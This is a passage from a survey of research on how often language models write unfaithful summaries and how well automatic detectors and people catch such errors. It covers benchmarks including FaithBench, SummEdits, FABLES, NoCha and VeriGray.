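FaithJudge can't replace a zero-shot detector in most uses. Someone checking a summary of last week's meeting doesn't have nine other summaries of it that experts have labelled. FaithJudge is useful for testing new models on a fixed set of passages, because experts only have to label the example summaries of those passages once.

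### How often models write unfaithful summaries

People labelled every summary in FaithBench, so its error rates don't depend on a detector. Annotators found a clear error in 40% of GPT-4o's summaries, 48% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 73% of Qwen 2.5 7B's. But the passages were chosen for their difficulty, so these rates would be much too high for ordinary text.

Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge, with o3-mini as the judge, to test newer models on the FaithBench passages and a set of RAGTruth articles. In the figures, the occasional unusable response counts as an error.

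| Writer | Unfaithful on FaithBench passages (of 72) | Unfaithful on RAGTruth articles (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 9% |
| o3-mini | 35% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 13% |

The same writer, scored by the same judge, can therefore look more than four times as error-prone on one set of sources as on another. Even the RAGTruth figures are probably somewhat high for ordinary articles, because the researchers removed every article on which the earlier models had made no errors.

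The choice of judge matters almost as much. In one comparison, three models used the FaithJudge method to check the same 511 responses from o3-mini, which included summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of businesses. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 29 of them unfaithful (6%), o3-mini found 64 (13%) and Llama 4 Maverick found 94 (18%). The judges agreed more about how to rank the models that wrote the responses. All three put Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini in the top two places and Llama 4 Maverick last.

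The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives later results on this mixture of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate of the models listed, 6.3%, while GPT-4.1 had 11.9%.

The largest comparison is Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard, which began in 2023 with about 1,000 articles. By late 2025, the best models' scores were so close that they barely distinguished the models, so Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones on subjects including law, medicine and finance. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Vectara prompts each model to use only the information in the passage and not to infer anything. Its own commercial detector, HHEM, then gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as unfaithful.

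By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at the relaunch, 3.3%. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were generally higher for longer articles and for complex ones, such as technical manuals. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures describe the state of the art in 2025.

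It is surprising that the stronger models did worse, and some of the difference may come from the detector. If *p* is the true share of unfaithful summaries, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly flags, then:

measured rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

If HHEM catches 60% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 2% of faithful ones, Gemini 3 Pro's measured rate of 13.6% would mean a true rate of 20%, because the detector misses so many errors. But if it wrongly flags 10% of Gemini 3 Pro's faithful summaries, the true rate would be only about 7%. False alarms can't be that common for Flash-Lite, whose measured rate was 3.3%, but they could be more common for a model that rewords the source more freely. Longer summaries could also raise a model's rate, since they have more sentences that could be wrong.

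The current detector's *s* and *f* aren't known, but related versions have had mixed results. HHEM-2.1-Open, the free version, had a balanced accuracy of 64.4% on RAGTruth's summaries and 69.4% on TofuEval's. A commercial version, HHEM-2.1, scored 55.3% on FaithBench.

Weak detectors can still rank summarising models correctly if their mistakes affect every model equally. Tamber and colleagues tested this by comparing rankings of the ten models in FaithBench, which form 45 pairs. The old Vectara leaderboard put 16 pairs in the opposite order from the human labels, while FaithJudge reversed only six. FaithJudge had an advantage because it had seen human labels for other summaries of the same passages, while Vectara's ranking covered many articles that weren't in FaithBench. Even so, 16 reversals out of 45 is a reason not to rely on small differences between models.

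Vectara was still updating the leaderboard in May 2026. According to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's guide to the project, the detector is now HHEM-2.3, which is closed, and the articles are private. Keeping the articles private stops developers from training models on them, but it also stops outside researchers from labelling a sample of the summaries to find out how often the detector is wrong.

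## Which errors detectors miss

Detectors usually catch an inserted "not" or a wrong number. They more often miss summaries that use the source's material but change its meaning slightly, and they tend to accept true statements that the source doesn't contain. Tests from 2026 suggest that newer models still have trouble detecting changes of meaning and errors about the order or cause of events.

### One swapped word

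The FactCC sentences that Laban and colleagues used in 2023 contained five kinds of planted error, with 25 sentences of each kind. The table illustrates each kind with the article about the baking contest, though only the pronoun example comes from the test. The figures are the share of flawed sentences that each detector rejected. For the language models, they are averages over all prompts.

| Error | Article | Flawed summary | Average of 17 language models | GPT-4 | *SummaC* |
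|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | Berry said she would not stay | Berry said he would not stay | 39% | 74% | 80% |
| Name | Channel 4 outbid the BBC | ITV outbid the BBC | 44% | 77% | 100% |
| Date | The show returns in autumn | The show returns in spring | 45% | 75% | 100% |
| Number | The hosts presented seven series | The hosts presented six series | 49% | 84% | 100% |
| Negation | Berry would not stay | Berry would stay | 56% | 82% | 100% |

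The averages are low mainly because several models accepted almost everything. LLaMA-13B, for example, accepted 89% of the correct sentences but caught no more than 14% of any kind of error. The averages are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of error than for judging how good detectors were. Even that comparison is rough, because there were 25 sentences of each kind and one sentence changes a score by four points. GPT-4's scores for pronouns, dates and names are too close to rank.

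Wrong pronouns were the hardest errors to detect for the average model, for GPT-4 and for *SummaC*, the older entailment method. One likely reason is that a pronoun carries little information, so a sentence with the wrong one still matches the source in every other respect. GPT-3.5-turbo caught 64% of wrong names and 67% of wrong pronouns, compared with 82% to 89% of each other type of error.

*SummaC* beat every language model on this simple test, but Laban and colleagues suspected that it was over-optimised for tests of this kind. Its balanced accuracy was only 58.8% on SummEdits, which has more varied errors.

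### Edits to longer summaries

SummEdits sorts errors into four kinds. This table reports balanced accuracies, and the average covers ten language models and three specialised detectors.

| Edit | Original summary | Edited summary | Share of unfaithful summaries | Average | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed name or phrase | An alliance with the Volscians endangers Rome | An alliance with the Romans endangers the Volscians | 78% | 61% | 82% |
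| Antonym | A method helps when training data is limited | A method helps when training data is abundant | 48% | 63% | 81% |
| Inserted fact | Staff must delete TikTok from work devices | Staff need not delete it from work devices, but should still remove it from personal ones | 22% | 64% | 87% |
| Inserted negation | A sales agent explains insurance plans and pricing | The agent explains the plans, but not the pricing | 18% | 70% | 93% |

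Changed names and antonyms were the hardest errors to detect, perhaps because they subtly alter an existing statement. Inserted facts became easier to detect as models improved. The question-based detector QAFactEval scored 64% on inserted facts, about the same as on antonyms, while GPT-4 scored six points higher on inserted facts than on antonyms.

Balanced accuracy understates these differences. Half of the score comes from faithful summaries, which were presumably the same for all four kinds of error. If so, GPT-4, which scored 11 points higher on negations than on antonyms, caught summaries with negations about 23 percentage points more often than summaries with antonyms.

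However, the four sets of summaries behind these scores overlap. The shares add up to 166%, so an unfaithful summary had about 1.7 kinds of error on average. The researchers classed the TikTok edit as an inserted fact, for example, but it also tells staff that they need not do what the original required. If a summary contains both a changed name and an obvious negation, a detector that catches only the negation gets credit for both, so the true score for changed names alone could be lower than 82%. GPT-4 also assigned most of the labels for kinds of error, and its F1 was 0.85 against 200 summaries labelled by hand.

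Overlap also helps explain why detectors did better on summaries with more kinds of error, since they need to detect only one error to classify a summary correctly. But a summary with all four kinds must include a negation, the easiest to detect, so the number of errors may not account for the whole improvement. Laban and colleagues also counted kinds of error rather than individual edits, so a summary with three wrong names counts as having one kind.

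Some detectors didn't improve steadily as summaries contained more kinds of error. PaLM 2's score, for example, rose from 66% with one kind to 80% with three, then fell to 69% with four. A careful writer's summary is more likely to contain one error than four, so the scores for a single kind of error are the better guide to practical use.

### Sixty summaries that every model accepted

The 60 unfaithful summaries in *SummExecEdit* that every model accepted contain errors subtler than antonyms or changed dates and numbers, which the benchmark leaves out. Only five faithful summaries were rejected by every model.

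All the models accepted the same 60 unfaithful summaries. That is only about 3% of the unfaithful summaries, but the models clearly missed some of the same errors. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 87% of the unfaithful summaries, often without good reason, which left only about 270 that every model could have accepted. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, there would almost certainly have been no summary that all of them accepted.

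The researchers read the 60 summaries and found mainly three kinds of error: information that isn't in the document, wrong inferences from it, and slight shifts of meaning. The benchmark of natural summary errors by Peisakhovsky and colleagues has examples of all three:

- **Information that isn't in the document.** A summary of a world title match calls the loser Australian, but the article doesn't give his nationality.
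- **A wrong inference.** An article reports that a man was attacked outside a bank and that two men were arrested on suspicion of murder. The summary says that he was stabbed.
- **A slight shift of meaning.** An article calls a space mission groundbreaking, and the summary applies the word to the research that the mission made possible.

Tang and colleagues distinguish a related error, stating an opinion as fact. In their example, a summary states that airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves, but this was only one speaker's view. Almost every word of such a summary appears in the source, so a detector that looks for matching content may miss the error.

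Some of the 60 may not be errors. A few of the benchmark's edits probably left the summary faithful, and good detectors would all accept those summaries. The researchers found errors to classify when they read the summaries, which makes this less likely, but they expected the summaries to be wrong.

### True statements that the source doesn't contain

Knowledge from training can mislead a language model when it checks a summary against the source. This can happen with outside-knowledge statements, which follow from the source only when facts from elsewhere are added. The model may accept such a statement because it is true, even though the source doesn't support it.

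Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 150 missed errors from each of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For all four models, the most common type of missed error was a correct detail that the source doesn't contain. In one example, the source reports that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, without naming it. A summary that names the asteroid Ryugu is unfaithful even though the name is correct, and one that names it Bennu is also false.

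That alone doesn't show that such additions are hard to detect, because they may have been the most common errors in the summaries. The researchers therefore had annotators replace the missed true additions with similar false ones, such as a different British city in place of London. The detectors caught 88.1% of the false versions. They might also have caught some of the originals on a second attempt, but probably far fewer. GPT-4o also rated most of the true additions as very likely to be true, which fits the explanation that its own knowledge caused it to miss them.

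Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built FHSumBench, a larger test of the same problem. They added a short description to a name in correct news summaries. For a summary that mentioned Belfast, the true description was "a city of the United Kingdom" and the false one was "a city in America". The source contained neither. The detector had to classify each summary by whether it was faithful and whether it was true, and an answer counted as correct only if both parts were right.

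| Detector | True description added | False description added | Nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 41% | 95% | 51% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 22% | 94% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, with evidence for each claim | 48% | 83% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, verdict only | 41% | 79% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, verdict only | 18% | 94% | 76% |

Only some of the low scores for true descriptions come from accepting an unfaithful summary, which is the mistake that matters for a detector. One summary described Scotland as a "home nation of the United Kingdom", which the source didn't mention. When GPT-4o gave only a verdict, it correctly called the summary unfaithful but also called it false, so it got no credit. When it reasoned step by step, it noted that the description was true but irrelevant, and concluded that the summary was faithful.

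To find out how common this was, Qi and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes on true descriptions when it reasoned step by step. In 19 of them, it accepted the summary as faithful because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the source supported the description. In nine, it called a true description false, and the other two were reasoning errors. If those 30 are typical, GPT-4o accepted about half of the summaries with true descriptions.

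Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o accept more summaries in general, including those with nothing added, which explains part of the fall from 41% to 22%. But it still caught 94% of the false descriptions.

The larger Qwen model did better than the smaller one on the other two kinds of summary, but much worse on true descriptions. We would expect this if knowledge is the problem, since larger models usually know more. A detector that knows nothing about Belfast has to check the source for the description.

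Looking up evidence for each claim helped somewhat. GPT-4o then judged 48% of the true descriptions correctly, but it caught fewer of the false ones. The evidence came from background descriptions as well as the source, so the detector still had to distinguish whether a claim was true from whether it was faithful to the source.

The contrast between true and false descriptions in FHSumBench is probably larger than in ordinary summaries. The researchers chose the false descriptions at random from unrelated ones, which can produce obvious mistakes, such as calling Belfast "a city in America". A writer is more likely to make a plausible mistake, such as naming the wrong asteroid. People also disagree about whether true additions should count as errors, and a detector that accepts them may be doing what some users want.

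### Which errors newer models miss

Models differ in the kinds of mistakes they make when detecting errors. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked three models to mark errors in short hotel descriptions that a language model had written from longer ones. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, marked far fewer errors than people did, but those it marked were accurate. GPT-4o marked far too many, especially supposed contradictions of the source, and often gave nonsensical reasons. Gemma 3 came closest to the mix of error types that people marked, but it marked too few statements that the source didn't mention.

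However, the human labels in that study were poor. Only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, one of which described a Dubai hotel as having a view of the Hudson River. Company experts checked a sample of the errors the annotators had marked and found that slightly more than half were not errors. The results therefore show that models differ in what they flag, but not which real errors each one misses.

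*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models on summaries of conversations. The models received examples of each kind of error and had to label whether each sentence contained it. All of them did poorly on changes of meaning, and GPT-5's balanced accuracy on them was 55%, close to guessing. The researchers suspected that the models were more lenient about such changes than the annotators, who had applied a fairly strict standard. If so, a model might detect a change in wording but not classify it as an error, and a clearer standard could help more than a more capable model.

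*LongNovel* (2026) shows a different weakness, using summaries of long stories with eight kinds of error. A model got credit only if its explanation identified the correct error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on events that contradicted the story, catching 79%. GPT-5.2 caught 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. Errors about what caused an event were also among the hardest for all models.

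In the baking story, a summary would get the order wrong if it said that Berry announced her departure before Channel 4 outbid the BBC. It would get the cause wrong if it said that the show changed channels because she was leaving. Her departure and the change of channel both happened, so a detector that looks up each event separately will find support for it. To catch either error, the detector has to compare two passages or work out how one event led to the other, whereas it can usually check a wrong number against a single sentence.

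Unclear labels don't seem to explain the difficulty. The two annotators for *LongNovel* agreed perfectly on errors of cause and had high agreement (0.82) on errors of order. But the errors were easier for them to find because, unlike the models, they saw each flawed summary beside a faithful one.

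## Summaries of books and long stories

A reader can check a summary of the baking story in a minute or two. Checking a summary of a novel can take hours, even when each claim is easy to judge, because the reader has to read the novel first. Researchers avoided most of this reading by hiring people who had already read the books. In 2024, such readers found most claims in model-written book summaries faithful, but models did poorly at detecting the unfaithful ones, even when given the whole book. Later models improved on the 2024 scores, but it is less clear whether they judge claims that depend on a whole book as well as claims that can be checked against one passage.

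### What readers found in book summaries

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, recruited 14 people who had read novels published in 2023 or 2024. The novels were new, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Five models summarised 26 of the books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers labelled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence from the book where they could. Although the readers already knew the stories, judging the five summaries of one book took a reader about 11 hours, or more than five minutes per claim.

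Claude 3 Opus wrote the most faithful summaries. Readers labelled 91% of its claims faithful, compared with 78% for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, 72% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 69% for Mixtral, an open model. For every model, partly supported claims were more common than plainly unfaithful ones. The summaries averaged over 20 claims each, and just five of the 130 contained only faithful claims.

The researchers analysed 205 of the unfaithful claims. About 39% were wrong about the state of a character or a relationship, 32% about an event and 11% about a cause. The book directly contradicted 37% of them. In one summary, for example, Maggie has a brief affair with a doctor, but the book states that they are married. Half of the claims could only be refuted by inference. In another summary, Patricia confronts June over a manuscript, but this never happens in the book. No single sentence rules it out, so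 a reader has to know every scene in which it could have happened.

### Detectors with the whole book

Kim and colleagues then tested two models as detectors on seven of the books, using 654 faithful claims and 69 unfaithful ones. They left out the partly supported claims as too subjective, which probably made the test easier than checking a real summary.

| Detector | Evidence supplied with each claim | F1 on faithful claims | F1 on unfaithful claims |
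|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations chosen by the readers | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five passages found by keyword search | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The whole book | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | The whole book | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The high scores on faithful claims mean little, because over 90% of the claims were faithful. On unfaithful claims, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 2 × 69 / (723 + 69) ≈ 0.17, the same as GPT-4 Turbo without any evidence. Claude 3 Opus did much better, at 0.58, but a detector with that score could still miss 42% of the unfaithful claims and be wrong in 42% of its warnings.

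Surprisingly, the readers' quotations helped much less than the whole book. They were often short, and a line that is conclusive to someone who knows the story may be unclear without the rest of it.

Claude 3 Opus wrote the best summaries but caught none of the unfaithful claims in them. This is weak evidence that it writes better than it detects, because at its usual error rate, its summaries of seven books would have contained only three or four such claims.

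### One passage or the whole book

In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) built a larger test, NoCha, from 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, 63 of them new. Readers of each book wrote most of the claims. The two claims in a pair concern the same event or character, but one is true and the other false. A model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and gets credit only if it judges both claims in the pair correctly, so guessing would score 25%.

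One pair of claims on the NoCha website concerns a supposed key, actually a cure for poisoning, found in a character's wooden chest. In the true claim, an expert named Nusis can't work out what kind of portal the key opens, and in the false claim she can. One model rejected the true claim, with the explanation that the key had not come from the chest. It then judged the false claim correctly, and its explanation did not dispute that the key came from the chest. A test that used only the false claim would have given the model full credit.

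GPT-4o had the highest score, 55.8%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4%. The open models all scored below 25%. These scores look worse than the balanced accuracies in other tests because they are for pairs of claims, which is stricter than scoring each claim separately. GPT-4o judged 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones correctly, for a balanced accuracy of about 77%. People who had read the books agreed with 148 of 152 labels on single claims, or 97%. If their four disagreements fell in four different pairs, their score on pairs would be about 95%.

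For 121 of the pairs, readers recorded how much of the book someone would need to judge the claims. The table compares the average score of six commercial models, which had the whole book, with GPT-4o's score when it received only excerpts found by keyword search.

| Evidence needed | Pairs | Six models, whole book | GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 15 | 59.8% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
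| One longer passage | 48 | 47.6% | 22.9% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 58 | 41.6% | 25.9% | 41.4% |

Claims that depended on the whole book were the hardest, as we would expect, but the 18-point gap is imprecise because only 15 pairs needed evidence from just a sentence or two. Models also failed on many of those 15, so gathering scattered evidence can't be the only difficulty.

Irrelevant text can also make claims harder to check. Karpinska and colleagues tested models on claims about single stories from four collections, supplying either the relevant story or the whole collection. The extra stories lowered Claude 3 Opus's score by as much as 44.5 points but made little difference to Google's Gemini models. The six models also did worse on speculative fiction, where general knowledge is less help, averaging 39% compared with 56% on historical novels.

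Some of the correct verdicts also came with wrong explanations. Three of the researchers checked explanations for seven books they had read. Among the explanations for correct verdicts, they found errors in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's, 22% of GPT-4o's and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's.

### Subtle errors in short stories

Detectors can do badly on stories even when length isn't a problem. The Reddit stories in *STORYSUMM* average 767 words, yet Subbiah and colleagues found no automatic detector with a balanced accuracy above 70%. GPT-4 scored 57.8% when it gave only a verdict and 52.8% when it reasoned first. The best method on the full set split each summary into claims and had GPT-4 judge them one by one, as in *FABLES*. It scored 65.3%. It caught 70% of the unfaithful summaries that all the human groups had caught, but only 52.5% of the rest.

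Many of these errors come from reading a story too literally. In one story, the narrator visits a grave and remembers a sweet, witty mother. Then the mother's voice calls the narrator a brat, and the narrator answers that at least the mother can't hurt them anymore. Summaries by three models all described the conversation as comforting or good-humoured. The opening lines support that reading, so a detector that reads them literally will make the same mistake as the summariser.

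People miss such errors too. The three freelance workers who had no help agreed almost perfectly with one another (0.85), but they missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. The researchers all gave the same initial verdict on just 46% of the summaries. A person can therefore read a short text carefully and still miss a misinterpretation, although many of the errors were obvious once someone pointed them out.

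### Have longer context windows closed the difference?

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. These tests required a window large enough for a novel, but a larger window did not make a model a better detector. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro's window was about eight times the size of GPT-4o's, yet on 354 NoCha pairs that both models attempted, Gemini scored 48% and GPT-4o scored 58%.

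The *FABLES* summaries suggest the same about writing. GPT-4 summarized each book in pieces of about 2,000 tokens and GPT-4 Turbo in pieces of up to 100,000, but their summaries were equally faithful. Larger pieces may have helped the models keep events in order. Readers complained about chronology in roughly a third of the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and in 46% to 62% of those by the other three models.

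The scores have since risen. Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025), in *CLIPPER*, reported that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, had the highest score on NoCha, 67.4%. They also trained small models on claims that Claude had written from chapter outlines. One, based on Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 28% to 76% on new claims of the same kind, but only from 17% to 32% on NoCha. The researchers think the gain was smaller on NoCha because its claims can depend on details that an outline leaves out. A benchmark built from outlines may therefore make detectors look better than they are.

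NoCha has also become harder to interpret, because models may know the books. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a sample of NoCha's public claims without any text from the books. It judged 80.2% of them correctly, when guessing would score 50%. The public claims are about classic novels, which models have probably read about in training. NoCha's novels from 2023 and 2024 are no longer new, so models may know those too.

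Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by having models invent backstories for characters in 13 books. A detector has to decide whether each backstory fits the novel, and 88% of the backstories require evidence from more than one part of the book. On 100 of the backstories, people were right 82% of the time and the best model 69%. The models received at most 20,000 tokens of excerpts, though, so their scores don't show how well they could do with the whole book.

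Having the whole book seems to help models answer questions about it. In *SagaScale* (2026), Claude Opus 4 with its reasoning mode on correctly answered 74.3% of questions about novels when it had the full text, 64.8% when it could search the text repeatedly, and 49.5% with a single simple search. With reasoning off, it scored 64.9% on the full text, but the grading program couldn't read the format of 12.4% of its answers, compared with 1.4% with reasoning on. If those answers were counted as wrong, they explain nearly all of the difference between the two full-text scores.

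By 2025, a model could also match an expert at finding evidence in a long book. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tested this using passages of literary criticism with a quotation removed. Given the whole book, Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the missing quotation 62.5% of the time, while a human expert did so 55.0% of the time on part of the data.

People can do much worse than models when nobody tells them which claim to check. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), researchers planted contradictions in stories, and an automatic checker found them with an F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.28 for human experts. The readers in the NoCha study had an easier job because they were given specific claims to check. Models also became much worse at detecting plot holes as stories got longer in the 2025 benchmark FlawedFictions, according to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods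 for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026).

None of these later tests repeats NoCha's comparison between claims that can be checked against one passage and claims that require the whole book, so they can't show whether the difference has disappeared.

A detector's instructions can also keep it from reporting an error that involves several events. One of the prompts for *LongNovel* instructed the model to score a summary from 0 to 5 and list error types only if the score was below 3. The model had to give 3 points to a summary with "simplified causality", so it could detect a distorted cause, follow the instructions, and never report the error. The prompt assigned 2 points to errors in time, so the model was supposed to list those.

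## Statements that only outside knowledge supports

According to a news article, the golfer Jack Nicklaus has received six green jackets. One model wrote in its summary that he has won the Masters Tournament six times. This is true, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but a reader who doesn't know the custom can't confirm it from the article.

Researchers disagree about whether such statements are faithful, and how they are counted greatly affects error rates. In VeriGray, a benchmark from October 2025, about 6% of GPT-5's summary sentences were plainly unfaithful. If doubtful sentences like the one about the Masters also count as errors, the figure is about 22%. As a detector, GPT-5 caught 71% of the plainly unfaithful sentences and wrongly flagged about 6% of the faithful ones.

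### Defining the doubtful cases

Ding, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built VeriGray for *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. They wanted definitions that didn't depend on how much each annotator knew. Let D be the source, E the facts about the world outside it, and s a sentence in the summary. D ⊨ s means that s follows from D, D ⊭ s means that it doesn't, and ¬s is the negation of s.

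| Class | Condition | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and everything in s has an equivalent in D | F-16s shot down a jet on 24 November, and investigators in Moscow opened its black box on Friday | On Friday, Moscow investigators opened the black box of the jet that F-16s shot down on 24 November |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but D leaves part of s unstated | Eugene will host the 2021 athletics championships without a bidding process, as Osaka did in 2007 | This is not the first time a host has avoided bidding |
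| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | José Aldo will defend his title for the eighth time, against Conor McGregor | This is McGregor's eighth defence |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s | Golfers hit five holes-in-one in a day, equalling a record, and Camilo Villegas hit two of them | Villegas equalled the record with his two |
| Outside-knowledge | D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s | Nicklaus has six green jackets | Nicklaus has won the Masters six times |
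| Ambiguous | Different readings put s in different classes | A factory moved away from Xiamen after protests in 2007 | The factory moved because of "pollution concerns and protests in 2007" |

The article supports the last sentence if 2007 refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the move, because the article doesn't date the move. A seventh class contains sentences that state no fact, such as an offer to tell the reader more.

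On a strict view, fabricated and outside-knowledge statements are both unfaithful, but VeriGray separates them. In the earlier example of a spacecraft landing on an unnamed asteroid, adding the correct name, Ryugu, would make the statement outside-knowledge, and adding Bennu would make it fabricated. The annotators searched the web to tell the two apart and had to cite a reliable page for every statement they classed as outside-knowledge. A true but obscure statement could therefore be labelled fabricated because the annotators found no page to support it.

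The definitions are less clear-cut than the symbols make them look, because E excludes knowledge of language, which annotators may always use, and there is no sharp line between knowing a language and knowing the world. Among golfers, for example, "green jacket" is almost a synonym for "Masters title". In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty in older fact-checking benchmarks. Judging one item requires knowing that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club. The researchers also list "H₂O stands for water" as something an annotator might not know.

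The outside-knowledge class also mixes two kinds of statement. The sentence about the Masters explains something in the article. A sentence adding that Augusta is in Georgia would belong to the same class, since E alone implies it, but an editor might cut that sentence and welcome the one about the Masters.

Ding and colleagues also have to assume that the source never contradicts outside facts. Anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so without this assumption, a single factual mistake in an article would put every fabricated statement about it in the outside-knowledge category.

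### FaithBench's "benign" and "questionable" labels

Bao and colleagues had already tried to set doubtful cases apart in FaithBench. They called an addition benign if it was clearly not in the source but world knowledge, common sense or logic supported it, so that a reader would find it acceptable or welcome. For example, a summary might say "Joe Biden" when the article mentions only "President Biden". They called a statement questionable if people might disagree about whether it was an error, such as "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes.

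Ding and colleagues object that these definitions are too subjective to apply consistently, since readers may disagree about what is welcome. They give four examples. In one, the article describes the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary gives the year as 2014. Every FaithBench annotator accepted this as consistent with the article, though working out the year takes outside knowledge. In another, the article says Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which became Syrian airspace in the summary. Every annotator marked this as a clear error, but Ding and colleagues considered the wording ambiguous. They chose the four examples to illustrate the problem, so these don't show how common it is.

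FaithBench's examples support the objection. One source mentions *Finding Dory*, its director and its screenplay without calling it a film. When a summary used the word "film", the annotators labelled it benign, because a reader can infer it or already knows it. Another source gives the number of confirmed cases in China and other countries as of 22 February 2020. When a summary called them cases of "the disease", the annotators labelled this a clear error because the source doesn't mention a disease. Most readers would infer "disease" at least as easily as "film".

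The word "logic" in FaithBench's definition of benign causes another problem. VeriGray counts a statement that follows logically from the source as implicitly supported and therefore faithful, but an annotator using FaithBench's definition could call the same statement a benign error.

FaithBench's annotators agreed less when doubtful labels were included. Agreement was 0.75 for clear cases, 0.68 when benign summaries counted as consistent, and 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third group. Bao and colleagues acknowledged that they needed a better classification. VeriGray doesn't show whether stricter definitions would help independent annotators agree, because its second annotator reviewed labels that the first had already chosen.

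Models also have trouble recognising benign additions. Tamber and colleagues used o3-mini with their FaithJudge method to classify summaries as consistent, benign or clearly wrong. Of the 84 summaries that annotators had labelled benign, o3-mini classified 51 as consistent, 23 as clearly wrong and only 10 as benign.

### How the definition changes error rates

The passages in VeriGray come from FaithBench. Ding and colleagues kept the existing summaries of the passages they selected, discarded the old labels, and added summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. The resulting 412 summaries contained 2,044 sentences. About 74% of the sentences were faithful (61% explicitly supported and 13% implicitly). About 15% were unfaithful, and most of these were fabricated. Another 9% depended on outside knowledge, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous.

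About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, and roughly another 16% were in the two doubtful classes. Its error rate therefore depends mostly on how those sentences count:

doubtful sentences accepted: about 6%

doubtful sentences counted as errors: 6% + 16% = about 22%

The choice of definition also changes how GPT-5 compares with other writers. The average error rate across all the writers is about 15% under the first definition and 25% under the second. GPT-5's rate is less than half the average under the first, but only slightly below it under the second. These figures are imprecise because each model wrote only about 30 of the summaries. With around 160 sentences by GPT-5, the true rate behind a measured 6% could easily be anywhere from 3% to 11%.

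The stricter count is reasonable here because the prompt included an instruction to rely solely on the text of the passage. A model that explains what a green jacket means has not followed that instruction, though someone who simply asks for a summary of a golf article may well want the explanation.

Whether to count true additions from outside the source as errors made less difference for earlier models, which had less knowledge. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues argued that such additions are acceptable if they improve the summary, but noted that researchers had reached no consensus. Accepting them lowered the error rate of their best system only from 73% to 65%, because few of its additions were true. In VeriGray, 9% of sentences depended on outside knowledge and 12% were fabricated, so over 40% of the sentences that the source neither supported nor contradicted were true. The proportion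 was higher for GPT-5.

FaithBench shows that the definition can also change how the models rank. For an early version of the benchmark, this table gives the share of each model's summaries that contained an error, with the model's rank among ten in brackets.

| Writer | Clear errors only | Questionable cases added | Benign cases added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1st) | 52% (1st) | 66% (joint 2nd) |
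| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 54% (2nd) | 62% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4th) | 62% (5th) | 84% (joint 7th) |
| Phi-3-mini | 64% (7th) | 74% (7th) | 79% (5th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far fewer clear errors than Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model, but ranks below it under the strictest definition, which also counts benign additions as errors. A developer who chose a model by that definition would penalise Claude mainly for additions that readers accept.

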